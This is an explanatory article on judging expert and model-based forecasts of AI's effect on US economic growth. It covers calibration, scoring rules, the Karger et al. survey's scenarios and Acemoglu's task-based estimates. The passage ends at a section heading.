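# How Much Weight Expert Economic Forecasts of AI's Impact Deserve

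## What does it mean to give a forecast weight?

Giving a forecast weight means deciding how far to move one's own estimate toward it. Economists, forecasting panels and AI companies publish widely different forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth, so anyone planning a budget or a pension fund around AI has to decide how much to believe them. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists and people with a proven forecasting record. The median forecast in each group was that the US economy will grow by about 2.5 percent a year up to 2030, slightly faster than government agencies project. In some of the theoretical work they review, growth accelerates without limit once machines can do both research and production.

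### Growth, and why one percentage point matters

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of the value that every industry in an economy adds: what it sells, minus the energy, materials and services it bought in. Real GDP strips out price changes, and "growth" here means the yearly rise in real GDP. It can rise because people work more hours or because they produce more in each hour. Output per hour worked is labour productivity, so as an approximation:

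GDP growth ≈ growth in hours worked + growth in labour productivity

Labour productivity rises for several reasons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency that measures it, splits the rise into parts in its handbook page *Office of Productivity and Technology*:

labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + capital's share × growth in capital per hour + labour's share × growth in workforce skills

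Capital's share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth left after counting more labour and more capital. Better technology raises it, but so do better management and economies of scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capital per hour grows 2 percent a year with a share of 0.35, skills grow 0.3 percent with a share of 0.65, and TFP grows 0.9 percent. Labour productivity then grows by 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9, or about 1.8 percent.

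A firm that buys servers for its staff raises labour productivity by increasing capital per hour, even if total factor productivity (TFP) does not change. A forecast that AI will add half a point to labour productivity growth is therefore a weaker claim than a forecast that it will add half a point to TFP growth.

Trend growth is the average rate around which annual growth fluctuates with recessions and recoveries. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that analyzes the budget for the US Congress, estimates potential GDP, which is similar to trend output. CBO (2026) projects that potential GDP will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036.

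A one-point difference in annual growth matters because growth compounds. At 2.5 percent a year, output doubles in about 28 years, and at 3.5 percent in about 20. (Dividing 70 by the growth rate gives roughly the doubling time.) After 25 years, the faster economy is 27 percent larger. Official forecasts differ by more than one point. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compares CBO's forecast of 1.8 percent a year through 2036 with the Trump administration's 3.0 percent. After ten years, that gap would make the administration's projected economy about 12 percent larger than CBO's.

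Forecasts of AI's effect come both as growth rates and as levels, which causes some confusion. Fortune (2026) reports CBO's estimate that output in 2036 will be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI. AEI describes CBO's estimate as an extra 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth a year from 2026 to 2036. These are the same forecast, since 0.1 point a year for ten years comes to 1 percent.

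### Who forecasts, and what kinds of forecast they make

The longest-running regular source of expert economic forecasts in the United States is the quarterly *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (SPF). The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Philadelphia branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, took it over in 1990. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) collected answers from 32 forecasters, who work at banks such as Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo, at universities and consultancies, and in one case at the Plastics Industry Association.

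Once a year the panel also forecasts average growth over the next ten years. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecasts were 2.10 percent a year for GDP and 1.80 percent for productivity, the latter up from 1.60 percent a year earlier. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is very roughly the growth in hours worked that the forecasts imply. Most of the growth these forecasters expect comes from productivity, so any effect of AI would matter most there.

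CBO usually publishes ten-year projections twice a year and separate ones reaching thirty years out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Forecasts and Projections*. Forecasts also come from the Federal Reserve's policy committee, the White House budget office, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Research panels are newer. Karger and colleagues' final sample had 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. AI companies and their executives also make predictions, usually in interviews and essays.

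These people produce different kinds of numbers. A point forecast, like CBO's 1 percent, is a single best guess. CBO aims its projections at the middle of the range of likely outcomes and calls them highly uncertain, but people usually repeat only the single figure.

A density forecast assigns probabilities to the full set of possible outcomes. Each SPF forecaster, for example, divides 100 percent among 11 ranges of GDP growth for each year to 2029. Many surveys ask only for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which give three points on the distribution. The range from the 10th to the 90th is an 80 percent interval, which means the forecaster thinks the outcome has an 80 percent chance of falling inside it. When Karger and colleagues pooled their economists' answers for growth over 2025–2029, the 80 percent interval ran from 0.73 to 4.56 percent, a spread that the single figure "2.5 percent"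 leaves out. For the same reason, Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), a blog post on a December 2026 poll of macroeconomists, plots the 10th and 90th percentiles alongside the median.

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a stated scenario comes true. Karger and colleagues described a "rapid" scenario in which AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their economists' median forecast under that scenario was growth of 3.5 percent a year in 2045–2049. An unconditional forecast already averages over the scenarios, and the same economists' unconditional median for those years was 2.5 percent.

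The two kinds fit together by simple arithmetic. The economists gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios average probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent. Take 3.5 percent growth for the rapid scenario and, as invented figures, 2.0 for the slow one and 2.6 for the moderate one. The unconditional forecast is then

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.5

The sum is exact for averages and only approximate for medians. A reader who thinks the economists are far too sceptical about AI can put the rapid scenario at 50 percent, shrink the other probabilities in proportion, and get about 2.9. Comparing one person's conditional 3.5 with another's unconditional 2.5 doesn't show whether they disagree. CBO (2026) is conditional on tax and spending laws generally staying as they are, but it is unconditional on AI and includes a best guess of its effect.

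### Calibration and sharpness

Judging a density forecast takes many forecasts from the same source, because a single outcome can't show it to be right or wrong the way it can for a point forecast. If someone gives a 10 percent chance of growth above 4 percent, and growth comes in at 4.2 percent, the forecast may still have been good.

A forecaster is calibrated, in the definition of Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, if the events to which she gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Sharpness is how narrow her ranges are. Suppose four forecasters each gave an 80 percent interval for the coming year's GDP growth, twenty years in a row (all figures invented):

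| Forecaster | Typical 80 percent interval | Average width, in points | Years the interval held, of 20 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.5 to 4.0, the same every year | 3.5 | 16 | Calibrated, not sharp |
| Boyd | 1.5 to 3.3, moving with the news | 1.8 | 16 | Calibrated and sharp |
| Cole | 2.0 to 2.8 | 0.8 | 9 | Sharp, badly overconfident |
| Dunn | −2.0 to 6.0 | 8.0 | 20 | Underconfident |

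Boyd's forecast deserves the most weight. Ames is honest but adds nothing to a table of past growth rates. Cole sounds the most expert of the four but is the most dangerous to rely on.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned this ranking into a rule that favors the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. To show why calibration alone is not enough, they simulated 10,000 rounds of a forecasting game. In each round the computer drew a "state of the world" at random and then an outcome scattered around it. An ideal forecaster knew the state, while a "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always gave the long-run spread of outcomes. Both forecasters' 80 percent intervals contain the outcome 80 percent of the time, but the climatological forecaster's are about 40 percent wider. A third forecaster handed each round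 to one of three students, each of whom made a particular kind of error. His forecasts still looked almost perfectly calibrated because the students' errors cancelled out.

Luck also matters when the record is short. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives twenty 80 percent intervals has about a 95 percent chance of seeing between 13 and 19 of them hold, so Cole's 9 is strong evidence against calibration, but a 14 would prove little. The problem is much worse for long-run forecasts. The SPF has collected ten-year productivity forecasts only since the early 1990s, so they cover just three complete decades that do not overlap. If a perfectly calibrated panelist had attached an 80 percent interval to each of those three forecasts, all three would hold about half the time. If her intervals actually held only half the time, all three would still hold one time in eight.

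### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. The logarithmic score is the most useful one for growth forecasts. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain of the right outcome scores 0, and all other scores are negative. Some writers flip the sign, so that lower is better.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes, and in no other way. The logarithmic score qualifies. Say she believes there is a 70 percent chance that productivity growth will top 2 percent next year, and reports a probability r. Her expected score is

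0.7 × ln(r) + 0.3 × ln(1 − r)

and this is highest at r = 0.7, where it equals −0.61. If she exaggerates and reports 90 percent, she expects −0.76. If she hedges and reports 50 percent, she expects −0.69. A more obvious rule, paying her simply the probability she gave to the outcome, goes wrong here: she would expect 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which keeps rising until she claims certainty.

Suppose two forecasters answer the same question over four years, and productivity growth tops 2 percent in three of them. One says 70 percent every year and scores −0.36 three times and −1.20 once, an average of −0.57. The other says 95 percent every year and scores −0.05 three times and −3.00 once, an average of −0.79. Both leaned the right way in three years out of four, but the more confident forecaster did worse than someone who said 50 percent every year and averaged −0.69.

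All the scores on the forecasting site Metaculus are versions of the logarithmic score, according to the Alignment Forum's *Scoring Rules*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that Good Judgment Open, the site from which some superforecasters come, uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Both scores require the forecaster to give a probability. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years. Claims that something "could" happen, without a probability, can't be scored whatever the outcome, so they don't add to a forecaster's record.

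### Weight

The weight of a forecast is the share w in

belief = w × expert forecast + (1 − w) × best alternative

where the alternative is whatever a person would have believed without the experts. Suppose the experts expect 2.5 percent growth, and someone who finds the case for an AI boom persuasive would otherwise have guessed 4 percent. With w = 0.8 she ends at 2.8 percent, and with w = 0.3 at about 3.6. The same sum works for probabilities. If experts give 10 percent to growth above 3.5 percent and her own estimate is 30 percent, a weight of 0.75 brings her to 15.

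How much weight a forecast deserves depends on the alternative. A hunch is easy to improve on, so a more serious comparison would be with the average of the past few decades or a worked-out economic model.

If the two estimates err independently and neither tends to be too high or too low, the w that minimises the expected squared error is the alternative's squared typical error divided by the sum of the two squared typical errors. For example, if the experts typically miss by 1 point and the alternative by 2, then w = 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8. Real errors are seldom independent, and combining many forecasts raises further problems, but the formula shows that w depends on how big the experts' errors will be this time.

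The forecasters' record is the natural basis for a weight, provided it covers the right horizon. CBO (2025) compares its forecasts with those of the administration and the SPF over the first two and first five years of each projection, going back as far as 1976. Nobody has a comparable record for growth in the late 2040s. Most superforecasters earned the name in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency, which is some evidence of good judgement but weaker evidence that they can forecast productivity in 2050. A person might reasonably give the same panel a weight of 0.9 on next year's growth and 0.5 on growth two decades out.

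The right weight also depends on whether the future resembles the past. If the typical expert error doubles from 1 point to 2 because the economy has changed, the right weight in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the experts' past record is unchanged.

### The hard case

A structural break is a lasting change in trend growth, as opposed to a good or bad year. CBO (2023) lists changes in the trend of labour productivity among the sources of its forecast errors, along with recessions, oil prices and the pandemic. Breaks are rare, so forecasters have few to learn from, and in its early years a break looks much like a run of good years. Kishor, in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, finds that the SPF's long-run productivity forecasts follow recent data closely and miss the turning points, including the 1990s boom.

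The largest claims about AI are that a structural break is coming, and a good record in ordinary decades is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge such claims. Suppose two forecasters are asked each decade for the probability that trend growth will jump, and one always says 1 percent while the other always says 10. In each decade without a jump, the 1 percent forecaster does better by about 0.1 on a logarithmic score. When a jump comes, the 10 percent forecaster does better by 2.3, enough to make up for 24 decades without one. If jumps come more often than about once in 25 decades, the 10 percent forecaster is the better one to follow, even though she could easily have a slightly worse record for her whole career.

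## What do surveyed experts expect AI to do to growth?

Most economists expect AI to get much better by 2030 and the US economy to keep growing at about its recent pace. The main evidence is a survey by Karger and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran it from October 2025 to February 2026 with researchers from the Chicago Fed and several universities. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public each spent about eight hours giving numerical forecasts of growth, productivity, employment and inequality in 2030 and 2050, and writing down their reasons.

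### Three futures for AI

Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for how capable AI might be by the end of 2030 and asked for a growth forecast under each. An ability counts as reached only if some AI system can do the work as reliably as a professional, for no more than the professional's pay. It counts even if nobody uses the system, which could happen because of regulation or slow-moving firms. The forecasters therefore had to judge how fast businesses would adopt what each scenario made possible.

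The table gives the economists' median forecasts of annual GDP growth, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets where the survey collected them.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by the end of 2030 | Average probability | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; robots that load a dishwasher in some homes, slower than people | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
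| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days; robotaxis that can go anywhere a human driver can | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Software work that no human freelancer can beat; years of research done in months or days; robots that do housework in any home faster than most people | 14.0% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| Unconditional | | | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) |

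Weighting the economists' median growth forecasts for the three scenarios in 2025–2029 by the average probabilities they assigned gives 2.5 percent, the same as their unconditional forecast. The probabilities have little effect on this figure because the three medians are so close together. If the economists doubled the chance of the rapid scenario to 28 percent and shrank the other two in proportion, the five-year forecast would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points.

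The institute ran something close to that experiment in February 2026, when it put a shorter version of the survey to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a separate group that answers questions every month. The median LEAP economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with a median of 10 percent in the main survey (the 14 percent in the table is an average). The LEAP economists still forecast 2.5 percent growth for 2025–2029. Their median forecast for 2045–2049 was 3.0 percent, half a point higher than in the main survey.

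The most surprising forecast is the median economist's 3.3 percent growth in the rapid scenario, where AI overtakes the best human workers within five years. That would be fast for the modern United States, which last had a decade above 3.5 percent in 1992–2001, according to Karger and colleagues' summary of the survey. It would still be slower than the 4.06 percent average of 1951–1973.

In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 10th percentile for annual growth in the late 2040s is 1 percent, well below today's rate, and the median 90th percentile is 7 percent, a rate at which the economy doubles in ten years. Some respondents explained in written answers how AI that can do nearly everything might leave the economy almost stagnant. People might leave work in large numbers, political unrest might follow, or the AI itself might cause a catastrophe.

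The other groups gave similar answers for 2030 and different ones for 2050:

| Group | Average probability of the rapid scenario | Unconditional growth, 2025–2029 | Unconditional growth, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
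| General public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The AI experts, about half of whom work at AI companies and half at think tanks, disagree a lot with each other. If the rapid scenario comes true, a quarter of them expect growth of 10 percent a year or more in the late 2040s, while another quarter expect about 3 percent or less. The top quarter of economists expect at least 4.5 percent. No group's median forecast is close to the 30 percent a year that some writers on explosive growth have discussed.

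### How much of the 2.5 percent comes from AI?

Karger and colleagues did not ask how much AI adds to growth, but their data allow two rough estimates. One comes from comparing the economists with forecasters who assume little effect from AI. The paper lists nine such forecasts for 2025–2029, including the Federal Reserve's from December 2025 and CBO's from February 2026. Eight are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the White House budget office's is 2.8 percent. So the economists forecast growth about half a percentage point above the usual official figure.

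The other estimate uses the economists' own slow scenario, in which they expect 2.0 percent growth, also half a point below their unconditional forecast. Neither comparison isolates AI's effect, because AI is already a useful assistant in the slow scenario and a world with fast AI progress might differ from a slow one in other ways. But both suggest that the economists expect AI to add roughly half a point to annual growth, about five times CBO's estimate of 0.1.

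The gap with official forecasts is wider for 2045–2049. The economists forecast 2.5 percent, about a point more than the only two official forecasts in the comparison that extend that far, CBO's 1.3 percent and the OECD's 1.6 percent.

TFP growth reflects technology more directly, and here too the economists expect a modest gain. Their median forecast is 1.2 percent a year in 2025–2029 and 1.5 percent in 2045–2049, up from 0.97 percent in 2025. CBO's figures are about 0.4 points lower in both periods. Karger and colleagues compare the gain with the IT boom of the late 1990s, which added about 0.65 points a year to TFP growth by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh's estimate. They describe the forecast acceleration as roughly half that size by 2030 and on par with it by 2050. This slightly overstates the gains, which are 0.23 and 0.53 points when measured from the 2025 rate, or about a third and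 four-fifths of the IT boom. In the rapid scenario, TFP growth reaches 2.0 percent and then 2.5 percent, so the gains would be about one and a half times and then more than twice the IT boom's.

The unconditional GDP forecast also doesn't show all the change that economists expect. It is 2.5 percent in both periods, but their median forecast for labour productivity growth rises from 2.0 percent to 2.5. Together, these forecasts imply that hours worked will grow by about 0.5 percent a year up to 2030 and not at all by the late 2040s, though the comparison is loose because the productivity figure covers only nonfarm business. Consistent with slower growth in hours, the economists expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 58.3 percent in 2050. CBO expects about 62 percent in 2050.

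The productivity forecasts are the first place to look for what economists think of AI as a technology, because GDP also depends on how many hours people work. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect productivity growth of 4.0 percent by the late 2040s but GDP growth of 3.5 percent, so they expect a faster-growing economy in which people work fewer hours in total.

### Why don't economists expect more?

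The reason economists give most often in their written answers is slow diffusion. They point to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise measured productivity because firms had to reorganise around them. Many expect robots to spread especially slowly. One economist wrote, "Power plants and robots need to be built first."

The St. Louis Fed estimated that in late 2024 generative AI assisted between 1.3 and 5.4 percent of all US work hours. Karger and colleagues asked what a later round of the same study would find. Without assuming any particular scenario, the median economist expects about 10 percent at the start of 2030 and 40 percent by 2050. In the rapid scenario, where AI can outdo people at most tasks, the median forecast for 2030 is 24 percent, which would still leave about three-quarters of working time without AI. If later rounds show much more use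 than these forecasts, the main argument for a modest growth forecast will be much weaker, well before the growth data can settle the matter.

A second set of reasons involves other forces that slow growth. The population is ageing and immigration has fallen, and some economists add trade wars, climate change and political instability. These are reasons to expect low growth overall, but they don't imply that AI will contribute little. An economist could believe that AI will add a full percentage point to growth and still forecast 2.5 percent.

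The third limit is physical. Data centres, power plants and chip factories take years to build, so the supply of computing power limits how much work AI can do, however capable it is. The economists expect AI to use 4 percent of US electricity in 2030, or 7.4 percent in the rapid scenario, up from an estimated 1 percent in 2024. On the same page, respondents saw a higher estimate from the research group Epoch AI, that AI could need around 10 percent by 2030.

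Of the three, slow diffusion lowers the forecast most, and it also depends most on analogy. The argument is strong if AI spreads like electricity, which needed new wiring and factory layouts. It is weaker for software that people can use on computers they already own, and weaker still if AI systems can do part of the reorganising themselves. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts emphasise AI speeding up scientific research, and many of the cautious economists agree that this channel has the most potential. Physical limits would slow growth even if firms adopted AI eagerly, but mostly in the first decade, since twenty years is long enough to build power plants.

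### Who answered, and who didn't

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them, about 3 percent, finished the survey. After removing those who did not meet the entry criteria, they had 121. They also invited 54 superforecasters, whom the institute already knew, and 38 took part.

Recruitment fell furthest short among well-known economists. The researchers wanted about 50 and invited every living Nobel laureate in economics, everyone on a standing panel of leading US economists, and 200 of the most-cited authors at US institutions, but only two joined the sample. Of the other 67 economists in the sample, 24 have written on the economics of AI and 43 on growth or technology.

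The economists who answered were younger and more European than those invited. Only 26 percent had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57 percent of those invited, and 35 percent were based in North America, compared with 55 percent. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of economists, with the most heavily weighted respondent counting about 13 times as much as the least. The correction left the unconditional forecast at 2.5 percent but lowered the rapid-scenario forecast for 2045–2049 from 4.0 to 3.5 percent, which suggests that experienced North American economists expect less growth from powerful AI than other respondents do.

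Weighting can't fix everything, because economists willing to spend a working day on a survey about AI probably differ from colleagues of the same age and continent who aren't. They may think AI is more important and so expect more from it. If so, the true average among economists is lower than 2.5 percent and closer to the official figures. It is somewhat reassuring that LEAP, which recruited its economists separately and drew many from top departments, also had a median of 2.5 percent for 2025–2029. But even the two panels' unconditional forecasts for the late 2040s differ by half a point, so the first decimal place of any long-run figure is unreliable.

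Another reason to be careful with the agreement on 2.5 percent is that respondents saw a chart of past growth next to the box where they typed their forecasts. The latest five-year average on the chart was 2.4 percent, and four very different groups then produced medians between 2.4 and 2.5 percent for 2025–2029. They could have agreed because they shared good judgment or because they all saw the same chart. Karger and colleagues suggest that the history may have anchored people too strongly. Experts earned $100 an hour, with $500 prizes for the best written reasons, but nothing for accuracy, so the payments did little to counter any anchoring.

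### What the 14 percent measures

Respondents were asked to imagine a panel of experts looking back at the end of 2030 and choosing which of the three scenarios best matches the world. They gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's "most commonly selected option". People often quote the 14 percent as the economists' probability that AI will outperform humans by 2030, but the question was about the panel's choice.

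The panel has to assign every possible outcome to one of three scenarios, so AI that does two-thirds of what the rapid scenario describes would probably count as rapid. Suppose an economist gives a 5 percent chance to AI that meets the full description and 9 percent to AI that falls short but comes closer to it than to the moderate scenario. She would answer 14 percent for the rapid scenario, although she gives only 5 percent to the event that newspapers would describe. Similarly, someone who expects AI to stall completely has to answer "slow", although the slow scenario includes robots that unload dishwashers.

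An earlier version of the question had a worse problem. In June 2025 the institute asked LEAP what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. Critics objected that the answers were predicted vote shares, not probabilities. A forecaster certain that the moderate scenario will win with half the votes would answer 50 percent for it, although she thinks it has a 100 percent chance of winning.

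One of the researchers defended using an imagined panel, because its verdict makes it possible to score forecasts on a vague question, and said the scenarios weren't designed to capture extreme outcomes. He agreed, though, that the report should say "best matching". By early December 2025 the institute had reworded the report to present the numbers as predicted votes. Karger and colleagues ask for a probability directly, which meets that objection. But they also showed respondents the June averages (29.8 percent slow, 47.9 moderate and 22.3 rapid), and the economists' figure for the moderate scenario was 47.4. The closeness may be a coincidence, since their figures for the other two scenarios were far from the June averages.

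The remaining ambiguity matters a great deal for anyone who cites the 14 percent as a forecast of AI progress. Karger and colleagues invite this mistake in their summary, which refers in one place to the chance of the rapid scenario "materializing" and in another to the chance that it is the closest match. The ambiguity matters much less for growth because the three scenarios have similar growth forecasts. Even a large error in the probabilities would shift the overall forecast by a fraction of a point.

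A similar ambiguity does affect the rapid-scenario growth figure. The scenario combines office work with robotics, and respondents who departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in office work and slower progress in robotics. Some of the economists who forecast 3.3 percent may therefore have pictured highly capable software but limited robots, a less dramatic change than the scenario describes.

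### What other forecasters expect

The SPF provides a check from professional macroeconomic forecasters. Their median forecast for productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3 percent in 2023 to 1.8 percent in the latest annual round. Kishor points out that the 1.3 percent forecast, from February 2023 in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, was lower than the previous year's. The median began to rise only a year later.

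The rise may have as much to do with good recent productivity figures as with AI. There is some sign, however, that the panel really expects faster growth. Faster trend growth should raise the return on investment, and so the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation). Kishor calculates that the long-run real rate implied by the same panel's forecasts has risen from about 1.0 to 1.7 percent.

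The academic economists' median forecast of productivity growth for 2025–2029 was 2.0 percent, and the SPF's ten-year forecast was 1.8 percent. The two groups were recruited in very different ways but nearly agree about productivity, so some of their disagreement over GDP must be about how many hours people will work. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups read the same official data. Both forecasts are close to the 1.94 percent productivity growth in the survey's 2025 baseline.

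Polls by the *Financial Times* add less than their headlines suggest. Semafor's *Economists expect AI to boost US productivity* (2026) reports on a *Financial Times* poll of 183 respondents in China, Europe and the United States, in which 21 percent thought the US lead in productivity would shrink. The poll gives the direction of the expected change but not its size. It also concerns the gap between countries, which would not change if AI raised productivity equally everywhere.

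The newspaper's regular poll of macroeconomists, run with the University of Chicago's Booth School, does ask for numbers, but mainly over short horizons. In the Clark Center's *Survey 21* (2026), the June round, 47 respondents answered questions about the date of the next recession and about unemployment and inflation up to the end of 2027. According to Econbrowser's summary, the median GDP path in the 30 November round was close to that of the November SPF. More respondents put the start of the next recession in 2029 or later than in any other period.

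When asked what would cause that recession, the macroeconomists most often chose a collapse in AI-related spending. In that case AI would affect growth through investment, long before it makes workers more productive. The economist Menzie Chinn, who writes Econbrowser, notes that the largest cloud companies plan to raise their capital spending by $500 billion over 2026 levels. That is about 1.6 percent of US GDP, although some of the money goes to imported chips and to data centres abroad. He also cites an estimate that the chip maker Nvidia alone accounts for about $700 billion in corporate commitments, and thinks that financing could suffer a bigger shock than current forecasts assume. If it does, AI could cause growth up to 2030 to fall short of 2.5 percent, even if the productivity gains later arrive on schedule.

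## Why do model-based estimates of AI's effect on growth differ so much?

Published model estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth of 15 percent a year by 2030. Several of the best-known estimates use the same formula, which multiplies a few inputs together. Economists who disagree only moderately about each input can therefore get results that differ by a factor of ten or twenty.

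### One formula, two answers

The formula rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the percentage saving multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. For example, if reviewing contracts made up 1 percent of GDP and AI made it 30 percent cheaper, TFP would rise by about 0.3 percent. The theorem is exact only for small changes in an efficient economy, but economists can use it without tracing how the saving affects every other industry.

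For AI, the activity is all the work that AI makes cheaper, and economists estimate its size by breaking it down:

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

An exposed task is one that AI could do or speed up. The last term is needed because AI saves only labour in these calculations, and labour is only part of a task's cost.

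The inputs of two influential papers from 2024 appear side by side in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, used

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

This is a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

That comes to 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. Their full range, as Karger and colleagues report it, is 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on adoption and on how many tasks are worth automating. With the other three inputs unchanged, the formula gives 0.5 points if 37 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating and 1.3 points if 95 percent are.

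Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time, and keeping each change, shows where the tenfold gap comes from. Raising the share of tasks exposed to AI from 20 to 60 percent increases his ten-year gain from 0.66 to 2.0 percent. If half of the exposed tasks are worth automating, the gain reaches 4.3 percent. A cost saving of 40 percent raises it to 6.4 percent, and changing the labour share adds the last 0.4 percentage points. Exposure has the largest proportional effect, and the labour share has very little.

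Acemoglu counts only the adoption he considers realistic in the near term, and concludes that most exposed tasks are low in value, beyond what AI can do reliably, or both. Aghion and Bunel start from ratings of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4 could do with extra software built around it. Both calculations treat AI's abilities as fixed. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 is weak evidence about what the AI of 2026 will do, even if it was fair for the systems he considered.

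In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested how improvements in language models affect the time professional work takes. He randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do tasks of about 26 minutes each with one of 13 models or with none. Each extra year of model progress cut the time they needed by 8 percent. In Acemoglu's framework, that trend implies that US productivity would rise by about 20 percent over a decade, some thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

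Better models can't explain all of that difference. An 8 percent cut every year for ten years reduces the time for a task by 57 percent. Replacing Acemoglu's 27 percent with 57 and keeping his other inputs gives a gain of only 1.4 percent. An estimate of 20 percent therefore requires assuming that AI also reaches far more of the economy, which the experiment didn't test.

The 8 percent yearly improvement is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 0 to 15 percent that barely excludes zero. All the models came out within about three years, so the estimate extrapolates a long way from a short trend. AI added $1.58 a minute to earnings on analytical tasks but only $0.34 on tasks that needed several outside tools. Merali's participants used a plain chatbot, though, so the second figure probably understates what AI agents can now do with tools. His experiment is good evidence against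 assuming a fixed cost saving, but much weaker evidence for the 20 percent figure.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts savings on work that people already do but omits new tasks and new products, which have been a large part of past growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that new tasks for workers roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but were only about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. The paper, from Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, is the most detailed attempt so far to extend the formula. Even in its model, new tasks only protect workers' share of income and add nothing directly to output.

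The formula also estimates only TFP, so it leaves out capital deepening, the extra computers and software that firms buy as AI makes them more useful. In the middle of the paper's three scenarios, AI raises TFP by 3.1 percent by 2030 and GDP by 8.3 percent. Most of the difference comes from a capital stock that is 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Since capital earns 40 percent of income, the extra capital adds about 5.5 percentage points to GDP. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is a TFP estimate, so it isn't directly comparable to a GDP forecast. The paper's most cautious scenario has nearly the same TFP gain as his, 0.7 percent, though over six years instead of ten, and its GDP gain is 1.6 percent.

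The formula's largest omission is AI's effect on research. It gives a one-time rise in the level of productivity, after which growth returns to its old rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. A microscope helps people make further discoveries, so if AI works like a microscope, its effect on growth could last. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, study what happens when AI automates the production of ideas, including the conditions under which growth would, in theory, speed up without limit. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), puts existing estimates of AI's effect at a few percent of GDP over a decade, and considerably more if AI speeds up innovation.

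Korinek and colleagues do include research, but it barely affects their results. They assume that AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research. If AI raises GDP by 5 percent, the research budget also grows by 5 percent, which raises TFP growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. Even in their most dramatic scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent higher than without AI.

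This result follows closely from how they built the model, in which physical tasks hold back research and new ideas don't improve AI itself. The economists call their research effects a lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the model, acknowledges that more than one outside reviewer thought the economists might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technology.

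### Three scenarios for 2030

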